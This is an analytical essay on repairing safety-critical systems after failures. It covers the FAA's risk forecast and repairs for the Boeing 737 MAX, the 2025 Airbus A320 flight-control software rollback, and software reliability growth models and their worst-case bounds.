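The decision to keep flying rested on a fly-fix-fly argument with a temporary repair. Under this argument, sensors would still fail occasionally, but pilots who knew how to respond would prevent nearly all of those failures from causing crashes, and Boeing would remove the software fault before many more sensors failed.

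There were reasonable grounds for this. Pilots already trained for a runaway stabiliser, and the crew of the previous Lion Air flight had survived. The Lion Air pilots had also never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals, so a crew that had read the directive should have been better prepared. But the directive did not mention MCAS by name either. The FAA explained, in written answers in a hearing record published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), that using a name that was not in the pilots' documents might have confused them in an emergency.

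FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson later defended the decision to the committee, saying the agency had not known the root cause at the time. But in the written answers, the FAA acknowledged that after the Lion Air crash it knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. Both statements can be true if "root cause" means the findings of a full investigation, which took a year. Even without those findings, the FAA knew enough to see that a single sensor failure could make the aircraft dive.

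### What the forecast of fifteen crashes meant

The FAA completed a fuller risk analysis on 3 December 2018, using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In simplified form, the calculation was

expected crashes = aircraft × years in service × sensor failures per aircraft per year × share of crews who fail to respond

The analysts assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and expected one crew in a hundred to fail. They predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over a service life of about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), though the House report gives the life as 30 years. Gizmodo Australia quotes the analysis as putting "total uncorrected fatalities" at 2,920.9.

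Sources also differ on what "uncorrected" meant. Some news reports say the forecast assumed that nobody changed anything. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure writes that the forecast already took the emergency directive into account and left out only the software fix. The committee's reading fits better with the assumption about crews. Polek explains in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) that the forecast assumed 99 crews in a hundred would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds.

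The result implies roughly what sensor failure rate the calculation used. If one crew in a hundred fails, 15.4 crashes require 1,540 sensor failures. Over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, that is one failure per 94 aircraft-years of service.

The committee converted the forecast into one fatal crash every two years. That is an average for the full fleet over its whole life. The FAA, however, had to decide about a much smaller fleet over the few months before Boeing finished the software, which was expected by July 2019. If 400 aircraft flew for eight months, the same inputs would give about three sensor failures and 0.03 crashes.

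This makes the decision look less reckless than the headline figure does. A 3% chance of losing another airliner is still high for a known fault, but a regulator might accept it rather than ground the whole fleet while a repair is prepared. The case for that choice would depend on whether the 3% estimate is right.

The waiting time was uncertain as well. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". If nothing else changes, the total risk to passengers grows in proportion to the time the repair takes. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which increased the number of flights on which a sensor could fail.

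### The Ethiopian crash and the input that failed

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The directive had been in force for four months. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes the captain's training record as generally above average. He had 103 hours on the MAX, and his first officer had 361 flying hours in total. An airline safety calculation has to cover crews like this one as well as crews with two experienced pilots.

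Airlines had about 240 737 MAXs at the time of the first crash and 387 at the time of the second. Between the crashes, the fleet accumulated about 113 aircraft-years of service. At one sensor failure per 94 aircraft-years, the FAA should have expected about one failure in that time, and flight 302 had one. A single event cannot confirm a failure rate, but it gives no reason to think the rate was badly wrong.

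The assumption that 99 crews in a hundred would respond correctly looks much worse. The first crew known to face the failure after the directive lost the aircraft, which would have had only a 1% chance of happening if the assumption were true. Other crews may have handled similar failures without reporting them, which would weaken this inference, but it would take many such cases to make the assumption plausible again.

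Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the crash. In late 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the outcome as catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of having told the FAA.

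The FAA therefore lacked an important result, but it could have asked for new tests. Besides moving the stabiliser, a false sensor reading could shake the control column continuously and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Crews had to recognise a runaway stabiliser despite these distractions. A simulator test with ordinary airline pilots who had read the directive would have measured the share who did so in time. Boeing and the FAA ran tests with airline pilots before the aircraft returned to service. Such tests would have been even more useful in November 2018, when the case for continuing passenger flights depended on how crews would respond.

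Officials at Boeing and the FAA thought it acceptable to rely on pilots. Boeing's representatives told the American Airlines pilots that MCAS had no single point of failure, because a trained pilot was part of the system. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said much the same to the committee's staff. Relying on pilots in this way is normal in cockpit design, and pilots do rescue aircraft from failed equipment. But this backup had failed in the Lion Air crash, and the directive relied on it again. The directive therefore needed separate evidence that the new instructions had made the backup work.

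Even modest doubt about the crews should have changed the estimate. Suppose the analysts had given a 90% chance that one crew in a hundred would fail and a 10% chance that half would. The average failure probability would then have been 5.9%, and the expected number of crashes by July would have risen from 0.03 to 0.17. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the assumption was wrong, which a single best guess leaves out.

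Congress later ordered an outside review of the FAA's method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) proposed improvements, including analysis of human reliability, software reliability and uncertainty. The reviewers could not judge the MAX calculation because FAA managers declined to discuss it with them.

The FAA has maintained that the risk analysis was only one of its tools, that it issued the directive before the analysis was complete, and that work on a permanent fix was already under way. This account is consistent with the dates, and it shows that the agency acted quickly, but not that it had good evidence the directive would work.

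### What the repair covered

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking data and wreckage from the second crash suggested a link with the first. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called this the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history.

Boeing began with a fairly narrow repair that changed when MCAS would activate and reset. The final version has several overlapping protections. MCAS now compares the two sensors' readings and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and a limit on its commands leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. If both sensors gave the same false reading, the comparison would miss it, but the other limits would still apply.

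With only two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so the safe response is to switch MCAS off. The aircraft then loses the function that Boeing added to give the column the required feel. The FAA and Boeing therefore also tested how the MAX behaves near a stall without MCAS.

Boeing also fixed the alert that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree. It was supposed to work on every MAX, but until the fix it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. The sensor's manufacturer added an independent check after repairs, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew passengers again. Pilots received new training and eight new or revised procedures.

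The most instructive repairs fixed problems that had played no known part in either crash. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the safety analysis for MCAS, they found that a failure in a flight-control computer, for instance in a single integrated circuit, could send false commands to the stabiliser. The pilots would have had to act quickly to save the aircraft. Boeing made each of the two computers monitor the other's trim commands, so that they can stop a false command without waiting for a pilot. The review also led Boeing to discover that some of the stabiliser wiring did not meet the FAA's separation rules, and Boeing moved it.

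The FAA described the computer failure as extremely remote, so airlines might have flown the aircraft for many years before it occurred. Even a perfect repair of the Lion Air fault would not have removed this unseen failure type. Engineers found it because the second crash had forced them to ask more broadly which failures of the stabiliser system depended on a quick response from pilots.

Testing alone could not have justified the return to service. Boeing ran more than 4,000 hours of flight and simulator tests. Even with no failures, that many hours would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 1,300 hours. The safety claim rested mostly on engineering analysis, which took up a large part of the FAA's 60,000 hours of review. The FAA concluded that there was no other evident single failure that could defeat the system. That conclusion is limited to what reviewers could find,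 and the agency's earlier approval was itself under investigation. But the FAA brought in experts who had played no part in the original certification, and other countries' regulators examined the same data.

### What airlines have learned from accidents

Commercial aviation is the best example of learning from failures. Flying has become far safer over the decades, partly because of accident investigation. Independent investigators publish their findings, and regulators can order the same repair on every aircraft of a type.

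FAA papers printed in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing record describe one example. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 burst near Sioux City, and the fragments disabled critical flight controls. The FAA extended its response beyond the DC-10 by reviewing the controls of other aircraft. It later learned that engine fragments could hit another model's rudder cables, and that cutting either cable during take-off could be catastrophic. The agency then surveyed rudder designs across the industry. Several recent models, including the Saab 2000 and the Dornier 328, already had duplicate rudder controls on separate routes.

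The lesson spread this far because engineers asked what else a burst engine could destroy. They also did not rely on bursts being rare. In a 2015 letter to Boeing, the FAA explained that a manufacturer had to assume an engine would burst and take practical steps to limit the damage, and could not substitute an estimate of how rarely bursts happened. If the FAA had treated the MAX's sensor the same way after the Lion Air crash, it would have assumed that the sensor would fail and asked for a design that could survive the failure.

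Redundancy also helps engineers learn from failures. When a backup works, the crew can land and report the fault, and engineers can study it without waiting for a crash. But someone has to report the fault fully and act on it, which did not happen after the Lion Air flight that preceded the crash.

The fall in accidents also reflects better engines, training and air traffic control, so repairing past failures does not explain all of it. Lessons from those failures are also applied to some aircraft later than others. In 1997 the FAA accepted a single loop of rudder cable on an earlier 737, under guidance for modified versions of existing aircraft, but warned Boeing that new engines would mean another review. The MAX had new engines, and in 2015 the FAA was still asking for a significant improvement to the MAX's rudder controls.

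An industry's long record is evidence that its methods work, but it is much weaker evidence about a new function on one model. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, but no earlier 737 had MCAS. The MAX's own record was short. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites unofficial industry estimates of roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights by the time of the grounding. Since there had been two accidents, this rate implies that the whole fleet had made about a million flights. It had made fewer in the 17 months before the Lion Air crash, so even a perfect record over those months could not have ruled out a rate of three fatal crashes per million flights.

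## The Airbus A320 recall of 2025: an update that brought a new weakness

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

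Four weeks later, Airbus and the regulators told airlines to change the software in a flight-control computer on up to about 6,000 aircraft before their next flight. They suspected a recent update, which Airbus had written as a safety enhancement and not in response to this kind of failure. But a repair also changes working software, so it can introduce a new fault in the same way.

### From one computer to 6,000 aircraft

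The elevator and aileron computer, or ELAC, turns commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. Each A320 has two ELACs. BEA, France's accident investigation agency, published some early data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as one ELAC took over from the other.

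JetBlue at first treated the problem as a faulty unit. According to the airline's report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, technicians identified ELAC 2 as the cause, replaced it and found no further faults. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that the aircraft was back in service within a week. Replacing the unit was a sensible repair for a broken computer, but if radiation had changed a number in the computer's memory without doing lasting damage, the old unit would probably have passed the same test, and a new unit running the same software would have had the same weakness.

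On 28 November, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) told airlines that one type of the computer, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software release L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous release, L103+, before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the change mandatory the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that it takes three hours of work per aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft still needed the change, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

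L104 was part of a programme that aims to make Airbus aircraft safer than the rules require. Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 among changes that make flight envelope protection available more of the time. This software keeps the aircraft within safe limits, for instance on speed and bank angle. L104 was meant to reduce accidents in which pilots lose control in flight.

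### How an update can make a flipped bit dangerous

High-energy particles pass through aircraft at cruising altitude, and one that hits a memory chip can flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset. The damage depends partly on which bit flips. A computer stores the number 5 in one byte as 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes the number to 4, while flipping the first changes it to 133.

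Software cannot stop the particle, but it affects what happens next. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Three channels can do the same calculation, so that two can outvote a faulty one. Software can also keep spare copies of its data. Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, where the program kept three copies of each critical value and could restore a corrupted one from the others. With only two copies, a program can detect an error but cannot determine which copy is correct.

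An update can leave these defences in place but add something they do not cover. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that it lacked spare copies of critical data. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Pont (2025) wonders whether the larger software left less memory for such copies, but calls this pure speculation.

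The effect of a flipped bit also depends on how often the program recalculates the value. If it does so 50 times a second, it overwrites the flipped bit within 20 milliseconds, and the elevator hardly has time to move. If an update reduces the rate to once a second, perhaps to save processing time, the error can last 50 times as long.

The update might also use an old value in a new way. Suppose that one release stores a reading only for the maintenance log, and the next also uses it to decide when to move the elevator. A flipped bit that caused only an odd log entry in the first release could pitch the aircraft down in the second. Ladkin (2025), in the same mailing-list discussion, similarly suggests that L104 may act on a combination of stored values in a way that L103+ did not.

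Airbus's instructions count against Ladkin's other suggestion, that L104 came with more sensitive hardware, because on many aircraft technicians load L103+ onto the same computer. Airbus says that earlier software on ELAC B is unaffected, as is every release for ELAC E, another type of the computer, so the weakness lies in the combination of L104 and ELAC B. EASA also attributed the problem to a software update, according to Castanet's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft*. It is still not known which change in L104 was responsible. Airbus had released no further explanation by May 2026, when Daniels wrote that engineers could only guess.

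A rough calculation shows how small the omission could be. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, describes a solar storm on 11 and 12 November 2025 that raised radiation at flight altitudes to nearly ten times its normal level. At the peak, memory in aircraft could have around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte, which implies a normal rate of about six. If the same ten bytes in each of an aircraft's two ELACs were unprotected, an error would then occur in them about once in 8 million flight hours. If 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, the fleet reaches 8 million hours in under six months. So ten unprotected bytes could cause an occasional upset somewhere in the fleet, if an error in any of them moved the elevator. Memory chips differ widely, so the real rate could be many times higher or lower.

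### How firm the diagnosis is

Airbus has described the cause more confidently than the investigators have. Its press release on the recall (Airbus, 2025) gave the public an even simpler account than Airbus gave the airlines. EASA replaced its emergency order eight months later with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), but did not state the cause any more firmly.

| Date | Document | What it says about the cause |
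| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 November 2025 | Airbus press release | Intense solar radiation may corrupt flight-control data |
| 28 November 2025 | Airbus alert to airlines | ELAC B with L104 is vulnerable to solar flares |
| January 2026 | NTSB preliminary report | ELAC software design is a possible contributing factor |
| July 2026 | EASA directive | A malfunction of the ELAC is a possible contributing factor |

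These statements can all be true, with radiation as the trigger and the software's inability to cope with it as the fault. The press release mentions only the trigger, which makes the event sound like bad luck, but the NTSB points to the software fault, which engineers can correct.

The Sun's role is the weakest part of the account. SIDC found no solar proton event in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. The November storm provides another test, because it came before the recall, while airlines were still flying with L104. If solar particles were the main danger, another upset should have been more likely during the storm, yet EASA's July directive still cites only the October event. This is not strong evidence either way, because five hours at ten times the normal radiation level would equal only about two days of ordinary exposure.

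Ladkin doubts more generally that neutrons cause most bit flips at altitude. About two decades ago he traced that claim to a single experiment, in which bits flipped much more often in one direction than the other. He thought this hard to explain if the particles had no electric charge. He was writing from memory and warned readers to allow for that. Jones (2025), replying to him, calls cosmic rays an established cause of bit flips. Ladkin accepts that memory chips on aircraft have suffered many such errors, and his objection is mainly about which particles cause them.

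It is harder to show that a flipped bit caused this particular upset. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation. This method can give the wrong answer if the real cause was not among the explanations tested. Airbus could strengthen the diagnosis by deliberately flipping bits in an ELAC running L104 and reproducing the same four to five seconds of movement. Even that would show only that a flipped bit can cause such a movement, much as AECL's microswitch experiment showed only what a failed switch could do. The diagnosis would be more convincing if the data recorded on the flight matched the simulated failure in detail and did not match the alternatives.

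The NTSB also sent components other than the ELACs from the aircraft to their manufacturers for testing, and later added a German company, Northrop Grumman LITEF, as a technical adviser. These steps may be routine, but similar upsets have had other causes. SIDC recounts that a Qantas A330 pitched down in 2008 because its flight-control software mishandled false readings from another unit.

The evidence that L104 weakened ELAC B is fairly good, since Airbus had strong commercial reasons not to announce this without cause. The evidence that the weakness caused the JetBlue upset is less firm, and little evidence supports the claim that a solar flare triggered it.

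### Going back to the old release

For the rollback to work, the fault only has to lie in something that changed between L103+ and L104. It does not matter whether the particle came from the Sun or elsewhere, or whether L104 lacked spare copies or refreshed a value too slowly. If the cause was something both releases share, or another component that sent the ELAC bad data, the rollback may have fixed nothing.

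Returning to an earlier release also has a practical advantage over writing a new fix. Engineers did not have to write code in a hurry, and technicians could confirm the change by checking a part number, so it was possible to require the fix before the next flight. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had no proven earlier release of MCAS to return to, and the aircraft kept carrying passengers while Boeing wrote a new one.

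Airlines also regained the service experience of L103+, but an old release can still have faults. EASA's July directive refers to earlier directives from 2018 and 2022 that also restrict which ELACs airlines may install. The rest of the aircraft, including other software and the crew's instructions, may also have changed in the meantime. Airbus told airlines that it would need to revise its flight operations documents to match the older computer, and EASA later required changes to flight manuals.

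The main drawback of the rollback is that it removes the protection L104 was supposed to add. Suppose that this protection would prevent one fatal accident in every 100 million flight hours, and that L104 causes an upset once in every 8 million. The rollback would then save lives only if more than 8% of upsets would destroy the aircraft. The one known upset did not come close to doing so. Airbus's alert gives neither rate, so an outsider cannot show that the recall reduced the overall risk.

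The recall was still a reasonable decision. L104 improved an aircraft that regulators already accepted as safe, but its new fault could in the worst case break the aircraft up. One mild upset is little evidence of how bad the next might be. The loss of L104's protection need not be permanent. Airbus said at the time that it expected to offer other solutions, and the July directive lets airlines install any later approved ELAC that does not have the affected configuration. But a new release that restores the protection will need its own evidence.

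Some operators avoid this problem by not updating. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that bugs have led US airlines to put off new flight-management software for the 737 MAX. Waiting avoids the new faults but keeps any old ones that the update would have removed.

### Showing that a change brought no new fault

A developer usually begins with a change-impact analysis, which traces everything that an update could affect. New code is connected to the rest of the system most obviously through the values it reads and writes, but also through shared resources. A new function may use memory that another function needed for its spare copies, or take up processor time and delay a calculation that the update did not change. The analysis must also cover the hardware, since L104's weakness appeared on only one of the two types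 of ELAC.

Responsibility for these connections can be split between companies. Thales makes the ELAC, but according to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, it told Reuters that the function in question relies on software outside its responsibility. If one company relies on the software to correct memory errors while the other relies on the hardware, each can do its own work properly and errors can still go uncorrected. There is no public evidence that this happened with L104, but a change-impact analysis should check for it.

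Regression tests then repeat earlier tests on the new release to confirm that what worked before still works. They are good at catching changes that break normal behaviour, but L104 could pass them every time on the ground with intact memory. To find this kind of weakness, engineers have to flip bits deliberately and see how the computer responds.

Such tests can be practical. If the important data occupy 10,000 bytes, there are 80,000 bits to flip. Flipping each one in 1,000 flight situations takes 80 million runs, which 100 test computers could complete in just over nine days at one second per run. The number of runs rises quickly if the exact moment of the flip matters, or if engineers also want to test the processor's internal memory. Even so, deliberate testing can produce in days an event that might take months to occur in a fleet.

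The remaining evidence comes from flying the new release. Suppose again that the fault causes one upset in 8 million hours. A flight-test programme of 1,000 hours would have a one in 8,000 chance of revealing it. An airline that first flew the release on 50 aircraft for six months would still have less than a 1% chance of seeing an upset. For a 95% chance, all 6,000 aircraft would have to fly for about 500 days. By the same arithmetic, if the rollback failed to remove the cause, the fleet would have to fly until about April 2027 for a 95% chance of another upset.

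Analysis, tests and early service often miss the same faults, so they make up for each other's gaps less than a developer might hope. Engineers who regard bit flips as a hardware problem may leave them out of the analysis and, for the same reason, out of the tests. Early service does not help if the trigger is rare. If each of the three missed one new fault in ten, and their misses were independent, only one fault in a thousand would escape them all. But if one new fault in twenty is of the kind that all three miss, at least 5% escape, which is 50 times as many.

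The aviation industry knew about this hazard. Daniels cites guidance from EASA and the FAA, and the advice that accompanies the main standard for airborne software lists triple storage of critical values among the common protections. The developers of L104 needed to ask whether protections that worked in L103+ still covered everything the new release could do, which did not require them to foresee a new physical effect.

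## What remains after the observed failures are fixed: IBM's fault data and the models built on such data

Even when every repair works and adds no new fault, a program still contains the faults that nobody has triggered yet. The classic evidence on how often such faults cause failures comes from E. N. Adams's study of several software products at IBM, published in 1984.

Adams wanted to know when customers should install IBM's fixes for defects discovered after release. A customer could install a fix before the defect caused trouble, which Adams called preventive service, or wait for a problem and then install the fix for it, which he called corrective service. Preventive service avoids some failures, but it takes work, and a fix can contain a design error of its own. The choice depends on how many failures each defect would cause if left unfixed. Adams therefore modelled failures as random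 events in running time, with a characteristic rate for each defect, and worked with the distribution of those rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, report that about a third of the faults in Adams's data each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Rates this low can be estimated because 10,000 machines running the same program accumulate 5,000 years of use in six months.

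Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive service came from removing relatively few high-rate defects, which customers found early in a product's life. He concluded that once a program had seen hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to leave most newly found defects unfixed until they caused a problem.

A rough calculation shows why. Fixing a 5,000-year fault prevents 0.0002 failures a year on one machine. If one fix in a hundred introduces a new fault that causes a failure every ten years, installing the fix adds 0.001 failures a year on average, five times as many as it prevents.

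The calculation is different for a manufacturer with 10,000 machines in service. The old fault causes two failures a year across the fleet until it is fixed. A bad fix would cause about 1,000 a year, but the manufacturer would soon notice, and if it corrected the fix within a month there would be about 80 failures. Since only one fix in a hundred is bad, the expected number of failures from attempting a fix is 0.8, which is what the old fault causes in five months. That risk is worth taking if a failure means restarting a mainframe. It is much harder to justify for a braking system, where 80 failures in a month could kill many people.

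Linger, writing from inside IBM, gives a bleaker account in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*. He says that the worst errors usually came from fixes to other errors, and that products often reached a point where new errors arrived as fast as engineers removed old ones. Linger was promoting a rival method, in which teams verify code before anyone runs it, which gave him a reason to emphasise the failings of debugging. But Littlewood and Strigini, citing Adams's study, similarly observe that in some large systems reliability levels off after a long history of fixes, and the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

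### How rare faults come to dominate

The table gives the expected state of an invented program after its machines have run for a combined 1,000 years. The program starts with 1,000 faults, about a third of them of the 5,000-year kind, and engineers repair each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure.

| Each fault causes a failure once in | Faults at release | Failures per machine per year at release | Faults left after 1,000 machine-years | Failures per machine per year by then |
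| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 30 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 years | 170 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 years | 470 | 0.94 | 64 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 years | 330 | 0.07 | 270 | 0.05 |
| All faults | 1,000 | 10.4 | 334 | 0.18 |

Fixing faults has cut the failure rate by a factor of nearly 60, although a third of the faults remain. Fixes made during the first 1,000 machine-years reduced the rate by about 10.2 failures per machine per year, but those made during the next 1,000 would reduce it by only about 0.12. The rarest faults, which caused less than 1% of failures at release, now cause 30%.

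How much this matters depends on how many rare faults there are. Suppose instead that each group of faults is ten times rarer than the one before but has ten times as many members, starting with 30 faults that each cause a failure once in five years and ending with 300,000 that each cause one once in 50,000 years. Each of the five groups then contributes six failures a year. This is called a heavy tail, because the number of rare faults makes up for their rarity. After 1,000 machine-years the engineers would have made more than 14,000 perfect repairs, but the failure rate would have fallen only from 30 a year to about 12.

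Adams's software does not seem to have been this bad, because fixing a few frequent defects gave most of the benefit. But *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* warns that errors that appear only after release, though individually improbable, often add up to a significant failure rate.

Self-driving cars may be closer to the second example. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares their training to learning the odds of a lottery from a million tickets. The sample would probably not include the grand prize, the outcome that matters most. He adds that a rare situation can be made up entirely of ordinary things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, even if someone is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it. Because ordinary things can combine in so many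 ways, Koopman considers the number of edge cases effectively infinite. This is an expert's judgement, not a measured distribution of rates like the one Adams used, but a developer who wants to rely on fly-fix-fly needs evidence that it is wrong.

### Reliability growth models

One of the earliest reliability growth models, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, treats all faults as equal. If a program starts with N faults, each causing failures at rate φ, then after i repairs

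failure rate = (N − i) × φ

The Jelinski-Moranda model assumes that each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, φ. An analyst finds the values of φ and the initial number of faults, N, that best fit the observed gaps between failures, then subtracts the number of faults already repaired from N to estimate how many remain.

Assuming that all faults cause failures at the same rate makes predictions too optimistic. Suppose a program's faults cause 0.004, 0.002, 0.001 failures an hour and so on, each half as many as the last, for a total of 0.008. If the two largest appear first, repairing them lowers the rate to 0.002. An analyst who believes the faults are equal sees an average drop of 0.003 per repair and concludes that less than one fault's worth of failures is left, so the next repair should bring the rate to zero. In fact, the next repair only halves the rate, as does the one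 after it.

Littlewood's correction was to let the faults have different rates. Large faults then tend to appear early, and a fault that has survived a long time is probably a small one. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, then

average rate of the faults that survive t hours = r / (1 + βt)

where r is the average rate at the start and β is larger the more the rates vary. When β is zero, all the faults are equal, surviving faults are no smaller than the ones already fixed, and the formula describes Jelinski and Moranda's model. For any larger β, each repair tends to remove less than the one before.

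Littlewood and Strigini show the effect in failure data from tests of a command and control system. After every ten failures, they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
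| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. If that trend continued, another tenfold improvement would take about 80 times as much testing. These results come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns in their work. NASA's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* says most data show an even less encouraging pattern, with a brief period of frequent failures followed by a long period at a constant low rate.

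The more realistic model does not always forecast best in practice. Tandem Computers (1996) compared nine growth models and found that the simple exponential model, which also treats faults as equal, was the most stable and the best at prediction. Tandem used the models to make decisions during testing, which requires only short-term forecasts. A model can do well at these and still be badly wrong about a failure rate a thousand times lower than any it was fitted to. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise against trusting any one model. They recommend applying several to the same program and checking how well each has predicted that program's failures so far. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) later took this approach with Waymo's test data in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

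Better statistics can improve these forecasts only up to a point, because failures become scarce as software improves. Most growth models also either assume perfect repairs or average out the occasional setback. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to the harm a single bad fix can do. Like Koopman, Kane and Black, they would want the software to run for a long time after each fix to show that the fix did no harm.

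### What a failure-free period supports

The 3/T rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate after T hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini ask how long the software is likely to keep going. They treat the failure rate as unknown, give more weight to rates that make a clean run likely, and average over all of them. For an observer who has no other information and regards every rate as equally plausible beforehand, the result is

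probability of a further t hours without a failure = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so a failure-free period supports about an even chance of another period of the same length. The airport's baggage tugs, which ran for 20,000 hours without a braking failure, have an even chance of running another 20,000 hours without one, which would take the fleet about ten weeks. The airport can be 95% sure of no braking failure for only the next 1,050 hours, or about four days of fleet operation. A system must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of running another billion without one.

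As in Rushby's argument, knowledge of how engineers built the software can support a stronger starting belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor is prepared to test for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by essentially believing it before the test.

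More recent work reduces the risk of choosing a convenient starting belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method in which an assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. The method then finds the lowest chance of future failure-free operation consistent with those statements and the test results. It can take past failures into account, which matters for a fly-fix-fly argument, but only as failures of the software under assessment. It cannot determine whether a repair has made an earlier failure irrelevant. Salako and Muhammad also warn that a small departure from the assumption of independent failures can change such results significantly.

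### A worst-case bound that counts the earlier hours

All of these estimates from a clean run leave out the hours before the last repair. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* gives a method that includes those hours and needs only the total exposure and the number of faults the program started with.

A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of causing none in T hours, and so of escaping repair. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is its rate multiplied by this probability:

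expected contribution = λ × e^(−λT)

Frequent faults contribute little because engineers have almost certainly found them, and very rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst case lies in between. The derivative of the expression with respect to λ is e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. At that rate the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so for N faults

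expected failure rate after T hours ≤ N / (eT)

For example, if a program starts with 100 faults and runs for a million hours, its expected failure rate is at most 100 / (2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours. A fault that would cause a failure every 100,000 hours has only about a one in 22,000 chance of remaining. One that would cause a failure every ten million hours probably remains, but it contributes only a quarter as much to the expected failure rate as a worst-case fault would.

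The bound holds for the invented program with 1,000 faults: after 1,000 machine-years it is 0.37 failures a year, about twice the 0.18 in the table. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if faults are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude in rate, the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of about four. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they later derived a tighter bound for faults whose rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve.

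The simple version rests on these assumptions:

- The developer knows N, or at least does not underestimate it.
- Operating conditions stay the same, so each fault keeps its rate.
- Someone notices every failure, and engineers diagnose and remove the fault at once.
- Removing one fault does not change the rates of the others.
- Repairs and updates add no new faults.

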